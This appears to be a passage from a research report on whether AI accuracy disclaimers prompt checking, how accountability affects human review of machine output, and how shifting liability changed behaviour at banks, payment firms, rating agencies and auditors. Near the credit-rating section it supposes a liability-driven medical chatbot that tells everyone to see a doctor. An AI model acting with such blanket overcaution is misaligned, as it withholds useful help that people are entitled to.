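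People who visited more ordinary web pages were no more likely to answer correctly, although those who consulted a second AI source were. Yazan and colleagues had chosen questions on which online sources conflict or are easy to misread, so searching often led people to the same mistake the chatbot had made. Checking would presumably help more when a question has one authoritative answer, such as the opening hours on a shop's own website.

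People report more checking than Yazan and colleagues observed. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. About 95% said they verified some answers but not all, and only 39 people said they never did. Yet nearly a third of the participants Yazan and colleagues tracked did not open a single non-AI page. Six quiz questions are not a fair sample of how people use AI in daily life, but the gap is a reason to be wary of studies that ask people whether they check.

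Yazan and colleagues did not test a warning. *Safety Nudges* (2026) comes closest to a trial of warnings and checking together. It tested a tool that shows warnings during chatbot conversations. Participants reported verifying less often while the tool was active than in the week before, and most later said they verified more once they no longer had it. These are self-reports, and participants may have used chatbots for different things in different weeks. Still, many described the tool as a safety net, and one said, "Without it, I sometimes don't think to check." People who rely on a tool to flag bad answers may assume that an unflagged answer is safe.

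Apparently nobody has yet run the trial that would answer this question most directly. It would show a general warning to some readers but not others, and log what all of them looked up.

### Why sources and specific warnings do better

Suppose a wrong answer would cost a reader $20, she thinks one answer in 25 is wrong, and a check takes $1 worth of her time. Checking would save her only 80 cents on average, so she doesn't check. A notice that AI can make mistakes doesn't change her decision, because she already assumed that it can.

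A link to the exact paragraph that answers the question might cut the cost of checking to 25 cents, which would make it worthwhile. A notice that the chatbot gets one in five questions about refund deadlines wrong would also change her decision. Checking one of those answers would save her $4 on average, and she could still leave the others unchecked when they concern different topics.

Blanchard and colleagues describe experiments that support both ideas. Kim and colleagues found in 2025 that people relied less on incorrect answers when the answers came with sources. Cabrera and colleagues found in 2023 that, in three kinds of task, people caught more of an AI system's errors after reading a description of where it tended to fail. Sources may mainly help people start checking, while descriptions of failures may help them find the error. Blanchard and colleagues note that nobody has tested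 this distinction.

Later work on citations is consistent with this. *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026) describes two online experiments in which a chatbot made claims about a set of data. When the chatbot was occasionally wrong, participants appeared to rate its wrong claims as less accurate if a citation showed how each claim related to the data. When it was always right, they tended to rate its claims as more accurate with citations than without. A good cue should lower ratings of wrong claims and raise ratings of correct ones, as these citations appeared to do, but the experiments didn't measure what people would have done about the claims.

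In ordinary use, most people don't open the sources an AI cites. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) reports that users clicked on ChatGPT's references only about 12% of the time and hovered over them about 22% of the time, and that engagement was even lower on other platforms. In the experiment by Yazan and colleagues, links the chatbot had supplied made up 1% of the non-AI pages people visited. One of the eight people Warren and colleagues interviewed said she would click on a source, but probably not if she was in a rush.

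Sources can also mislead readers who never open them. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) found that leading chatbots cited at least one web page in 85% to 98% of their news answers, but those that cited most often were not reliably the most accurate. Readers who take a link alone as a sign of accuracy would be better off without it.

Statements of confidence have a similar weakness. In an experiment with 5,151 people, Warren and colleagues showed each participant a screenshot of a single chatbot answer, often marked with high or low confidence. People rated the low-confidence answers at 3.62 out of 5 for accuracy and the high-confidence ones at 3.77. This small difference was about the same whether the answer was right or wrong. Some interviewees thought a confidence figure was the chance that the answer was correct, while one took high confidence to mean that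 the system had already "double-checked" and that she didn't need to. A confidence figure added to encourage checking could therefore discourage it.

### Repeated warnings and trust

If one answer in 25 is wrong, a notice that appears under every answer is a false alarm 24 times out of 25, and people will probably stop reading it. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that their reminder might lose its effect over time for this reason, and suggest showing warnings only where errors are particularly common. Their participants answered only four questions, while regular users of ChatGPT may have seen its notice thousands of times. Short experiments with an unfamiliar reminder therefore probably overstate the effect of a permanent one.

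A warning could make people trust AI more, by making it seem honest about its limits. Todkar (2026) proposes this in *The Transparency Trap*, based on a survey in which 52 people rated short passages of advice about finance, medicine and AI. One respondent wrote that the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence in it.

The idea is plausible but the evidence for it is thin. It comes from a few written comments, and the placement of the disclaimer had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them. Even people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.26 for those who saw one in a banner at the top, so it is doubtful that the question measured influence at all. In the larger experiment by Spearing and colleagues, ChatGPT's notice had no significant effect on trust in either direction.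 (AI labels are a different matter: in some studies, they made readers doubt true and false headlines alike.)

Marketing may influence trust more than disclaimers do. As Blanchard and colleagues point out, the organisation that warns customers about its AI system is often also advertising it as reliable. In 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, began a campaign against such deceptive claims. In one of the first cases, DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 for marketing its chatbot as the equivalent of a human lawyer without evidence. A claim like that implies that checking is unnecessary, and a disclaimer under the chat box is unlikely to change the mind of a customer drawn in by it.

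### The decline of medical disclaimers

Language models have largely stopped adding disclaimers to their medical answers, although the general notices have stayed on screen. According to *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (2025), the share of answers to medical questions that included a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% in 2022 to 0.97% in 2025. For interpretations of medical images, such as mammograms and chest X-rays, it fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. These figures don't cover the models of 2026, which may behave differently.

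The paper recommends that developers make medical disclaimers compulsory and adapt them to the severity of the case. The experiments give more support to adapting disclaimers than to making them compulsory. A stock sentence at the end of every medical answer, like the notice under the chat box, would not help patients tell a correct dose from a dangerous one.

In one example, Warren and colleagues showed participants a chatbot's answer about the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. The correct version gave a starting dose of 100 mg twice a day and the incorrect version gave 500 mg. Both told the reader to consult a healthcare professional. Participants were slightly more sceptical of medical answers than of answers about houseplants or physics, but every medical answer included this advice, so the experiment cannot show whether the advice contributed to their scepticism.

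Blanchard and colleagues found no study that varied the subject of the answers to see whether people check some subjects, such as medicine, more carefully than others. In the survey by Warren and colleagues, though, 39% of respondents said that high stakes prompted them to double-check.

### New York's accuracy-warning bill

In 2026, the New York legislature voted almost unanimously to require anyone who owned, operated or licensed a generative AI system to display a clear and conspicuous notice on its interface that the output "may be inaccurate". Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed the bill on November 20, according to *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (Campbell, 2026).

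Hochul said she supported "thoughtful, smart guardrails on AI" but objected that the bill applied to every generative system regardless of context. It would have covered artistic work that nobody expects to be factual, and she thought this might conflict with constitutional protections for free speech. Trade groups representing companies including OpenAI and Meta had lobbied against the bill and raised the constitutional problem. Netflix and the Motion Picture Association had also lobbied the governor on it.

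Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez introduced the bill after Meta's chatbot generated false sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including them, in 2024. Vanel said he had worked with the industry on the wording and believed it was flexible enough for different kinds of platforms.

Hochul objects to the bill's breadth, and a narrower bill could exclude fiction and art. But the experiments give little reason to expect that the notice would have led to much more checking. ChatGPT already displays such a notice, so the law would mainly have affected systems such as Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which has its warning in the terms of service and not on the screen where people type. The notice would also have done little to protect people in the sponsors' position. The sponsors were third parties, so a warning on Meta's chatbot could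 have protected their reputations only if the people who asked about them had checked the answer. Vanel hopes to reach a compromise with the governor's office when the legislature returns in 2027.

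## Do people check machine output more carefully when they must answer for the result?

Someone often has a chance to catch an AI system's error before it reaches the reader, such as the employee who approves a chatbot's draft reply or the doctor who reads a computer's report on a scan. A deployer that cannot disclaim responsibility has a reason to make this person answer for what she approves. In experiments, people who must answer for their work sometimes check automated advice more carefully. The effect depends on what they must answer for and when they learn that they must, and more careful checking does not help them find errors they could not recognise.

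### Accountability in the flight simulator

The question comes from aviation, where the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied in the 1990s what happens when pilots rely on computers that are usually right. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights, keeping a marker on a moving target while watching four gauges and a map. Half had a computer aid that announced events and recommended responses. The aid failed to announce six events out of 100 and gave wrong instructions for another six.

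Students without the aid missed an average of 0.18 of the six unannounced events, while students with it missed 2.44. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the gauges or the map contradicted them. The researchers had told these students that the aid could fail and that the other instruments were always accurate. The students even underestimated the aid, guessing that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. They were relying on a machine that they thought was wrong nearly one time in five. (The aid still did more good than harm overall, raising correct responses from about 84 in 100 to 89.)

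*The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias* (Burdick, Skitka and colleagues, 1996) proposed accountability as a remedy. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) then tested several kinds of it in *Accountability and Automation Bias*, using a similar simulated flight. Different groups of students had to answer for their overall performance, the accuracy of their decisions, how well they tracked the target or how fast they responded. A comparison group did not have to answer for anything. Students who answered for overall performance or accuracy missed fewer events and followed fewer wrong instructions. Answering for tracking or speed did not reduce these errors.

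This makes sense because a student who is accountable for her tracking has a reason to watch the target, and one who is accountable for her speed can save time by accepting the aid's answer without checking it. A company that judges its support staff by how many replies they approve per hour also holds them accountable, but in a way that discourages checking.

Professional pilots responded differently from students. In *Automation bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues imposed accountability on airline pilots in a simulator and found no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable for how they used the automation double-checked it more and made fewer errors. Perhaps the pilots already felt as accountable as an experimenter could make them. Or being conscientious may lead pilots both to feel accountable and to double-check, in which case making a careless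 pilot feel accountable might not make him check more.

People can also feel less accountable when their organisation leaves it unclear who is responsible. *Psychological pathways to responsible generative AI decision-making among teachers* argues that this happens when a teacher can say that the model suggested something, or that the policy did not specify who should check it. On this view, a school should name the decision-maker before a decision is final.

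### When accountability makes people think

Having to answer for a decision can lead people to examine it, but it can also lead them to guess what others want to hear or to defend what they have already done. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed the research and concluded that only certain kinds of accountability make people think harder and more self-critically. People need to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will be accountable to an audience whose views they don't know. The audience should care more about how they reached the decision than about the result. It also helps if the audience is well informed, wants accuracy and has a legitimate reason to ask.

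Philip Tetlock said in an interview for *The Tricky Psychology of Holding Government Accountable* (Beck, 2017), "Most forms of accountability do not have beneficial effects on judgment and choice."

*Social and Cognitive Strategies for Coping With Accountability* (Tetlock, Skitka and Boettger, 1989) reports an experiment in which 325 people gave their opinions on four issues, including capital punishment and university tuition. The researchers promised some participants confidentiality and told others that they would have to justify their opinions to another participant, who was liberal, conservative or of unknown views. Half the participants wrote down their thoughts before giving their opinions, and half afterwards.

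People who knew their audience's views shifted their own opinions towards those views. People who didn't know, and who wrote down their thoughts before committing to a position, considered more sides of each issue. Those who had already committed to a position spent more of their effort justifying it.

An employee who signs off AI output has a reason to look for problems if she knows before opening a draft that she will have to explain her approval. If she learns this only when a customer complains, she already has a decision to defend. But advance notice was not enough in the experiment, since even the people who wrote their thoughts last had known from the start that they would have to justify their opinions. An approval form that asks for reasons after the reviewer has clicked "approve" will therefore tend to collect justifications. The form would probably work better if the button appeared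 only after she had recorded what she checked.

The condition about the audience is harder to meet at work, where employees usually know what their manager wants. They can easily please a manager who bought the AI system to save money by approving its drafts, or one who distrusts AI by rejecting them. A better audience would be a colleague from another department who checks a sample of approved drafts and whose only known preference is for accuracy. A customer or a court might also be better, but an employee who never expects to meet either will think mostly about her manager.

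### Judging the process or the result

Liability for harm usually begins with a bad result, but Gill, Lerner and Meosky (2016), in *Reimagining accountability in K–12 education*, report that behavioural research finds few benefits from judging people by results alone. Doing so can cause stress that makes careful thought harder, and it does not tell people how to do better. The paper lists four things that make people feel accountable: someone is watching, others can trace the action to them, they expect to give reasons, and they expect consequences that depend on how well they did. A reviewer's signature on an AI draft lets others trace the review to her, but it does not make her expect to give reasons unless someone asks her what she checked.

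When people are judged on their process, they can follow the prescribed steps just to be able to say they did. With AI output, this can become sham review. There is also good evidence that judging people on results sometimes works better. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017), in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, ran a ten-month tournament in which more than a thousand people forecast world events, such as whether Russia would annex more Ukrainian territory. Those who answered for their accuracy did better than those who answered for following good forecasting practice, and the gap grew over time. Both groups did better than forecasters who answered for neither. Answering for process did make people better at sharing what they knew, and answering for both process and accuracy led to more accurate forecasts than answering for process alone.

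The forecasters could learn from their results because each question eventually had a clear answer. An employee who approves a wrong reply about refunds may never hear about the error. It therefore makes sense to judge results when errors surface quickly, as when a customer tries to use a wrong price, and to look more closely at the process when errors stay hidden.

Neither kind of accountability is certain to have an effect. Both failed to reduce bias significantly in *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias*, an experiment on moral judgment that did not involve AI. The paper cites a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others) which found that accountability alone did not strongly motivate better performance.

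### What prompts checking in small businesses

For *Making Generative AI Workable at Work*, Abdulhamid, Nyairo and colleagues (2026) interviewed 27 people at 21 small and medium-sized businesses in Kenya and Nigeria between July and October 2023. The interviewees said that producing a draft with AI was rarely the hard part. Most of the important work came just before the draft went to a client, when they had to turn it into something they could defend. The researchers call this "release work".

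Interviewees' work before releasing AI output included checking drafts against the standards of their trade and looking for real sources when the AI's references did not work. They also ruled out AI altogether for some tasks. The prospect of an outsider seeing the result prompted the checking, even when the person doing it worked alone.

In many of these businesses, the person who used the AI was also responsible for the quality of the client's work and the firm's reputation, unlike the employee in the earlier example, who bore only a fifth of her company's loss. The interviewees' situation also roughly fits Lerner and Tetlock's condition about timing, because they knew before they sent a draft that a client would judge it.

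The interviewees also had local knowledge that the AI lacked. Drafts often contained errors about local institutions, languages or places, and someone who works with a Kenyan regulator every week can spot a mistake about it without much research. Interviewees rewrote the text, substituted local sources or tried another tool, and sometimes gave up on AI when fixing the output took more effort than it was worth.

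The interviews show what prompted people to check, but not how many errors they missed. Interviewees may have overstated how carefully they worked, and they were describing the AI tools of 2023, whose mistakes were easier to notice. Abdulhamid and colleagues also do not claim that the businesses represent small firms in general. Still, the accounts suggest that a deployer might get its reviewers to check more by putting them in contact with clients than by adding another line to a policy.

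### How effort changes when the AI is confident

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured how much effort people put into checking facts when they see an AI system's confidence level. The August 2026 version describes two rounds of an experiment they ran in 2024. In the first, 1,501 American adults each judged whether 30 statements based on Wikipedia were true. They saw an estimate by OpenAI's GPT-4o of the probability that each statement was true, and could search the web before answering. Each correct answer earned them 35 cents, and greater accuracy also raised their chance of winning $20.

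The researchers had adjusted the AI's estimates to match how often the statements were true, so that, for example, about 80% of the statements rated at 80% were true. They explained this to the participants, who spent about 40% less time on statements the AI rated as certainly true than on those it rated at 50%.

In the second round, about 2,000 people judged some statements with the AI's estimates and some without. The estimates reduced how often people reported using an outside source, from about 69% of statements to 63%, and the average time they took, from about 48 seconds to 45.

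It is partly sensible to put less effort into checking answers when the AI is confident. Considering only the 35-cent bonus, a perfect check of a statement the AI is 50% confident in is worth 17.5 cents, because it removes an even chance of losing the bonus. If the AI is 95% confident, the check is worth 1.75 cents. The bonus would have to rise to $3.50 for the second check to be worth as much as the first.

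Liability could raise the stakes in this way, but the experiment cannot show how people would respond, because Agarwal and colleagues paid everyone at the same rate. Even with higher stakes, people would have the most reason to check when the AI seemed unsure. That is efficient if the AI's confidence is reliable, as it was in this experiment. But most chatbot answers come without a probability that has been tested for accuracy, and a false answer may sound as sure as a true one. An accountable employee who concentrates on checking the answers that seem doubtful could therefore easily miss the errors that matter.

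### Looking harder and finding more

Accountability can make a reviewer examine more AI drafts, but it does not make her better at finding the errors in them. If she finds only 9% of the errors in the drafts she examines, as Huang and colleagues' model implied for one clinician, she will catch only 9% of all errors even if she examines every draft.

The students in the flight simulator did not have this problem, because an accurate gauge was always on the screen. They needed only to look at it and believe it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick still found two causes of error. The students' attention slipped, so they missed events the aid did not announce. They also followed its wrong instructions, partly because they believed its judgment was better than their own. Making people look at contrary evidence will not help if they still believe the machine.

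In the fact-checking experiment, extra effort seems to have improved accuracy only slightly. Agarwal and colleagues estimated how often participants would have been right using only their own information. Showing participants the AI's estimates reduced their effort, but lowered this figure by only about 0.1 percentage points on average, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The figure fell more, by 2.7 points, for statements that the AI rated as probably false. If liability only restored the lost effort, it would therefore prevent few errors in a task like this one.

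Participants were also overconfident. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true, and of those they called definitely true, 16% were false. The researchers estimated that eliminating this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 percentage points, while eliminating participants' tendency to give the AI too little weight would have raised it by 0.1. Higher stakes don't necessarily correct overconfidence, because someone who is certain that an answer is right sees nothing to gain from checking it, however much she would lose if it were wrong.

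A company can do things here that an employee can't, such as hiring reviewers who know the subject, putting the relevant document next to each draft, or choosing which cases a person should see. In the second round, people who saw the AI's estimates and decided every case were right 72.3% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74.9% when the AI decided the cases where its confidence was high and people decided the rest. A company that bears the loss from errors has a reason to find such arrangements, whereas blaming the employee for each error only pressures her to try harder.

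The division of work between people and AI matters more as AI improves. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that GPT-5.6 Sol, with access to the web, would classify 86.4% of the statements correctly by itself. If people saw its estimates and made every final decision, accuracy would fall to 83.0%, assuming that they responded as participants did to GPT-4o. The researchers also examined 20 of the model's apparent mistakes and found that the official answer was wrong or ambiguous in 12. Still, the estimates show how requiring a person to decide every case could add errors, even if everyone who decides is trying hard.

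### Rejecting good advice

An accountable person may also protect herself by ignoring the machine. Suppose an AI system disagrees with a doctor's usual treatment for 100 patients and is right about 70 of them. She would make 30 errors if she followed the AI and 70 if she kept to her usual treatment. Suppose also that she is blamed for every error she makes by following the AI, but for only one in five of those she makes by keeping to her usual treatment. She can then expect blame for 30 patients if she follows the AI and for 14 if she doesn't. Rejecting its advice protects her, but 40 more patients get the wrong treatment.

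This behaviour is defensive because it reduces her risk of being blamed without reducing harm. In De Chiara and colleagues' model, a deployer worried about its reputation similarly avoids AI even when using it would be worthwhile. A reviewer who rejects many drafts defensively can also appear careful. To tell defensive rejection from careful review, a company would have to check how many of the rejected drafts were right.

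Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, in *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, suggest another way accountability could lead people to reject good advice. Earlier research found that people penalise algorithms more heavily than human advisers for being imperfect. Accountability makes people examine advice more critically, so an accountable manager who hears that an algorithm is right 94% of the time may dwell on the other 6%. Aghazadeh and colleagues designed an experiment to test whether a high but imperfect accuracy rate increases people's reliance on algorithms less when accountability is greater.

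Doctors may be especially likely to reject good advice, because some of them already give AI too little weight. Agarwal and colleagues compare their fact-checkers with radiologists from an earlier study. On a scale where 1 is roughly the correct weight for the AI's prediction, the fact-checkers gave it 0.8 and the radiologists gave it 0.26. They suggest that professionals may understand their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs may trust the advice but misjudge their own abilities. Neither group's liability varied, so the comparison cannot show that fear of blame caused the difference. But if radiologists expected more blame for following a wrong prediction than for ignoring a right one, they would have a further reason to discount the AI's predictions.

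Blaming people only for wrongly overruling a system would instead lead them to follow it too often. If a hospital disciplined doctors only when they overruled an AI system that turned out to be right, a doctor who checked its advice and found a probable error would still be safer from discipline if they followed it.

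## What happened in other industries when responsibility for errors was moved?

There is little field evidence on how AI disclaimers affect checking. However, courts and lawmakers have changed how much banks, credit rating agencies and auditors stand to lose from errors, and researchers have studied how these firms responded. The stakes were much higher than in the experiments, but it is harder to be sure what caused the results.

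### Cash machines in Britain and the United States

By the early 1990s, banks in several countries were arguing with customers about "phantom withdrawals", cash-machine withdrawals that the customers denied making. In the United States, Dorothy Judd sued Citibank over such withdrawals. The bank said its systems could not be at fault, and the judge ruled that this placed "an unmeetable burden of proof" on her. The Federal Reserve then required banks to refund disputed withdrawals unless they could prove that the customer was committing fraud.

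British banks continued to deny that their systems were ever at fault. *Why Cryptosystems Fail* (Anderson, 1993) reports that when customers complained, the banks told them they were lying or mistaken, or that a friend or relative must have robbed them. Ross Anderson, a computer scientist at Cambridge, was advising hundreds of customers who were suing the banks.

Customers could not check for themselves, because a fault might lie in the card, the network, the bank's software or a branch's procedures, and only the bank could examine these. In *Liability and Computer Security*, Anderson describes a police constable who came home from holiday to find his account empty and complained about six withdrawals totalling £460. His bank had him prosecuted for attempting to obtain money by deception. Evidence at the trial showed that the bank had not looked at its computer logs until the trial was under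 way and had not investigated another 150 to 200 disputed transactions.

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, Anderson reports that American banks suffered much less fraud than banks in Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, where the customer had to prove the bank wrong. He says banks in those three countries became careless until epidemics of fraud forced them to pay attention.

The American banks also spent less on security. British banks bought special hardware to protect customers' PINs, while most American banks used ordinary software. Anderson concluded that the hardware was for "due diligence rather than security", because a British bank could point to it when contesting a customer's claim. An American bank had to refund the customer anyway, so it had no use for equipment that only improved its legal position. This is a company-wide version of sham review, and it suggests that an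 AI deployer's spending on checks is a poor measure of how well it checks.

British banks also knew little about how often their machines went wrong. In June 1992, a government minister said that errors affected at most two of the three million withdrawals each day. As the customers' lawsuit proceeded, the official figure rose in stages to one in 34,000, about 44 times the original rate. Anderson guessed one in 10,000, since branch staff turned complainants away and many people would never notice a single wrong debit. A bank that can dismiss complaints has little reason to count them, and without a count it cannot tell whether its checks are working. The same would be true of an AI deployer whose disclaimer always held up.

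False claims by customers cost the average bank in the United States only about $15,000 a year, though British bankers warned that automatic refunds would lead to a huge number of false claims.

Anderson's comparison of countries does not establish that liability caused the difference. He gives no fraud rates for the two systems, and he drew on interviews with former bank employees and criminals, and on statements from the customers who were suing. Crime could also explain part of the gap. Anderson notes that organised criminals in many countries ignored cash machines for years, and losses rose dramatically once they took an interest. He also did not set out to test a theory of liability. In *Security Economics*, Anderson (2012) recalls that the lower American spending puzzled him until 2000, when the economist Hal Varian suggested that moral hazard had made British banks lazy.

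### Refunds for transfer fraud

Britain has since made its banks responsible for a different kind of loss, the authorised push payment scam, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money from their own account. British consumers lost £460 million to these scams in 2023. Banks that had joined a voluntary code refunded 68% of their customers' losses that year. Firms outside the code, excluding one bank with its own refund guarantee, refunded 17%.

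Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to refund most victims of domestic scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms each pay half. They can deduct up to £100, and can refuse a customer who did not take enough care unless the customer was vulnerable. Before this, receiving firms generally paid nothing, although they are well placed to spot accounts that criminals use to collect money.

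The Payment Systems Regulator, which wrote the main rule, commissioned an outside review of it from Frontier Economics. *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) compares the rule's first year with April to December 2023, before firms knew its final terms. Adjusted for the time of year, the value of scams was about 21% lower, a fall of £73 million a year. Losses per £1 million transferred also fell, from £181 to £116, so the drop wasn't due to fewer payments alone.

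(The banking trade body, UK Finance, reported a rise in claims in 2025. It counts claims when firms close them, so its figures include many scams from before the rule, whereas Frontier Economics counted scams by the date of the payment.)

The rule applied to every firm, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Frontier Economics examined whether fraud fell most at the firms with the most to lose. The five firms that had received the most fraud relative to their payments cut their fraud rates by between 52% and 94%. Among the five that had received the least, the largest cut was 23%, and some made no cut.

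This pattern fits the theory that liability made firms more careful, but chance would produce a weaker version of it. The firm with the worst fraud rate in a given year has often had bad luck as well as bad controls, so its rate will tend to improve the next year regardless of the law. Some of the worst firms may also have been catching up with the rest of the industry.

Firms' actions and statements are therefore important evidence. Firms reported better monitoring, more specialist staff and more holds on suspicious payments. One firm that was not part of the voluntary code said its chief executive had led a review of its fraud controls because of the new liability, which it called "the main driver behind the investment". Firms that had already been refunding most victims more often described refining their existing controls. The economic model predicts this difference, since the rule raised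 these firms' share of responsibility by less.

The regulator had also tried publicity. From October 2023 it published figures on how well the largest banking groups dealt with scams. Firms used these to compare themselves with rivals, but few said the figures had led them to invest. Frontier Economics also found no clear evidence that customers left the banks that did badly. Reputation is the main incentive left when a company disclaims liability, and here it seems to have been much weaker than having to pay.

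One worry about the rule was that customers would take less care if they expected a refund. There is no evidence that they did, but only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the rule existed, so most could not have changed their behaviour because of it. Firms rejected 3% of claims up to March 2026 because the customer had not been careful enough (PSR, 2026). Firms told Frontier Economics that this exception was hard to use, so the customers behind the other 97% of claims were not necessarily careful.

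The benefits look smaller once other effects are counted. Firms spent an extra £44 million to £56 million a year on preventing fraud and handling claims, leaving a net gain of £17 million to £29 million. But some fraudsters seem to have switched to payments that the rule does not cover. Consumers' losses on transfers abroad rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If the rule caused that whole increase and also prevented £18 million of scams that victims are slow to report, the net effect is between a loss of £4 million and a gain of £8 million a year. Frontier Economics still thinks the rule was probably worthwhile, because fraud would otherwise have grown.

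Online platforms, where 69% of the scams begin, pay nothing under the rule. Some of the people Frontier Economics consulted thought this left out the companies best placed to prevent fraud. This resembles the problem in De Chiara and colleagues' model, where making only the deployer liable gives the developer no reason to improve its system. The PSR plans to hold a formal consultation on its policies in December 2026, according to its *APP scams policy roadmap* (2026).

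### Credit ratings after the financial crisis

A payment firm that has to refund fraud victims might protect itself by blocking too many honest payments. Frontier Economics found some extra delays and obstacles, mainly for riskier payments, but little evidence of serious harm. Overcaution was a bigger problem when Congress increased the liability of credit rating agencies.

Rating agencies such as Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch grade bonds by how likely the borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, they gave high grades to complex mortgage investments that later defaulted in large numbers. Investors found it hard to sue because the agencies could argue that ratings were opinions protected as free speech. An investor generally had to show that an agency knew a rating was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was accurate.

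The Dodd-Frank Act of July 2010 made it easier for investors to sue credit rating agencies. An investor could now sue an agency that had knowingly or recklessly failed to carry out a reasonable investigation before issuing a rating, which in effect made the agencies liable for not checking. The Act also made it easier for the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, to penalise them.

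In *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings*, Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) test whether ratings improved after the Act. If the agencies investigated more thoroughly, their ratings should have become more accurate, and investors should have reacted more strongly when a rating changed. But an agency is much more likely to be sued for a rating that is too high than for one that is too low, so it could protect itself by lowering its ratings without learning more about the borrowers.

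The study covers 26,625 ratings of American corporate bonds between January 2006 and May 2012. The table shows the main changes after the Act. The odds are adjusted for the companies' finances and other factors. A "false warning" is a low rating for a bond that did not default within a year.

| Measure | Change after Dodd-Frank |
|---|---|
| Odds of a rating below investment grade | 1.19 times as high |
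| Odds of a false warning | 1.84 times as high |
| Average fall in bond price after a downgrade | 0.65%, down from 1.02% |
| Average fall in share price after a downgrade | 1.25%, down from 2.46% |

Investors reacted to upgrades much as before. This suggests that they still trusted good news from the agencies but had begun to discount bad news, because they knew an agency might be downgrading a bond to protect itself.

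These results depend heavily on the adjustments. The economy was recovering, and the unadjusted share of false warnings fell from 44.8% to 39.2%, but the researchers estimate that it should have fallen further given how much the borrowers' finances had improved. They found larger effects in industries where Fitch had a small market share. Moody's and Standard & Poor's had more to lose from a damaged reputation there, and the odds of a false warning rose about eightfold. A general economic recovery would not obviously explain why the effect was larger in those industries.

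A more basic limitation is that the study could hardly have detected the improvement Congress wanted. None of the bonds in the sample defaulted within a year of receiving an investment-grade rating, either before or after the Act, so there were no missed defaults to reduce. The sample also excludes the mortgage investments that prompted the law. Their earlier ratings had been much worse, so more careful investigation might have helped there.

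Another part of Dodd-Frank made agencies liable as experts for ratings that appeared in the official documents for new bonds. As Dimitrov and colleagues describe, the agencies refused to let issuers include their ratings. The market for asset-backed securities (bonds backed by pools of loans) froze, and the SEC suspended the rule for them. The rule stayed in force for ordinary corporate bonds, but the agencies avoided it by continuing to refuse.

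Overcautious ratings can also hurt the companies that receive them. In *Unintended Consequences of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Rating Risk*, Arthur and Rabarison (2021) find that companies with low ratings reduced their borrowing and investment after the Act, compared with similar unrated companies. The low-rated companies had good reason to fear another downgrade, whatever their finances.

An AI deployer could respond to liability in the same ways. If patients can sue over false reassurance but not over a needless trip to the doctor, a medical chatbot that tells everyone to see a doctor is legally safe but not very useful. A deployer that had to pay for every error but received little of the benefit could also withdraw the chatbot, even if it was useful.

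### Company forecasts and cautionary language

Dodd-Frank also denied rating agencies a legal protection that works much like an accountability disclaimer. The safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 generally protects a company from liability to investors for an inaccurate forecast if the company identified the statement as a forecast and included meaningful cautionary language. Under Dodd-Frank, rating agencies' statements no longer counted as forecasts for this purpose.

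The safe harbour requires more specific warnings than AI developers require of themselves. A company's cautionary language has to identify important factors that could make the forecast wrong, such as the expected loss of a large customer. "This forecast may contain mistakes" would probably not qualify. The law therefore protects companies that give the kind of specific warning that seems to help readers most, although a company can write one without checking its forecast any more carefully.

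The rating agencies lost the safe harbour at the same time as Congress made them easier to sue, so the changes in their ratings cannot show what the safe harbour did by itself. A better test would use companies' own profit forecasts, comparing the same companies' errors before and after 1995 at times when their profits were about equally hard to predict. A rise in the number of forecasts would not show that companies took less care, because Congress wanted them to publish more, and they could do so while preparing each one as carefully as before. Average accuracy could also fall without any loss of care if companies with unpredictable profits started publishing their forecasts.

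### Auditors who sign and auditors who are named

When an audit firm checks a company's accounts, one partner leads the work. Britain and the United States have both tried to make this partner feel more responsible. Britain requires the partner to sign the audit report in their own name. American partners still sign only the firm's name, but since January 31, 2017, the firm has had to name the partner on a separate form, due within 35 days after the report first appears in an SEC filing.

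Researchers can't directly observe how carefully an auditor worked, so they look for signs in the company's accounts. One common measure is "discretionary" or "abnormal" accruals, the part of reported profit that comes from accounting estimates and that the company's business does not seem to explain. Large abnormal accruals may mean that managers adjusted the results and the auditor let them.

*Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature* (Carcello and Li, 2013), the best-known British study, compares British companies before and after the rule, and with similar companies in the United States and other European countries. Audit quality appeared to improve. According to the summary in *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality*, abnormal accruals fell and fewer companies reported profits that just met a target. Audit fees also rose significantly,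 which could mean that auditors did more work or charged for the added personal risk.

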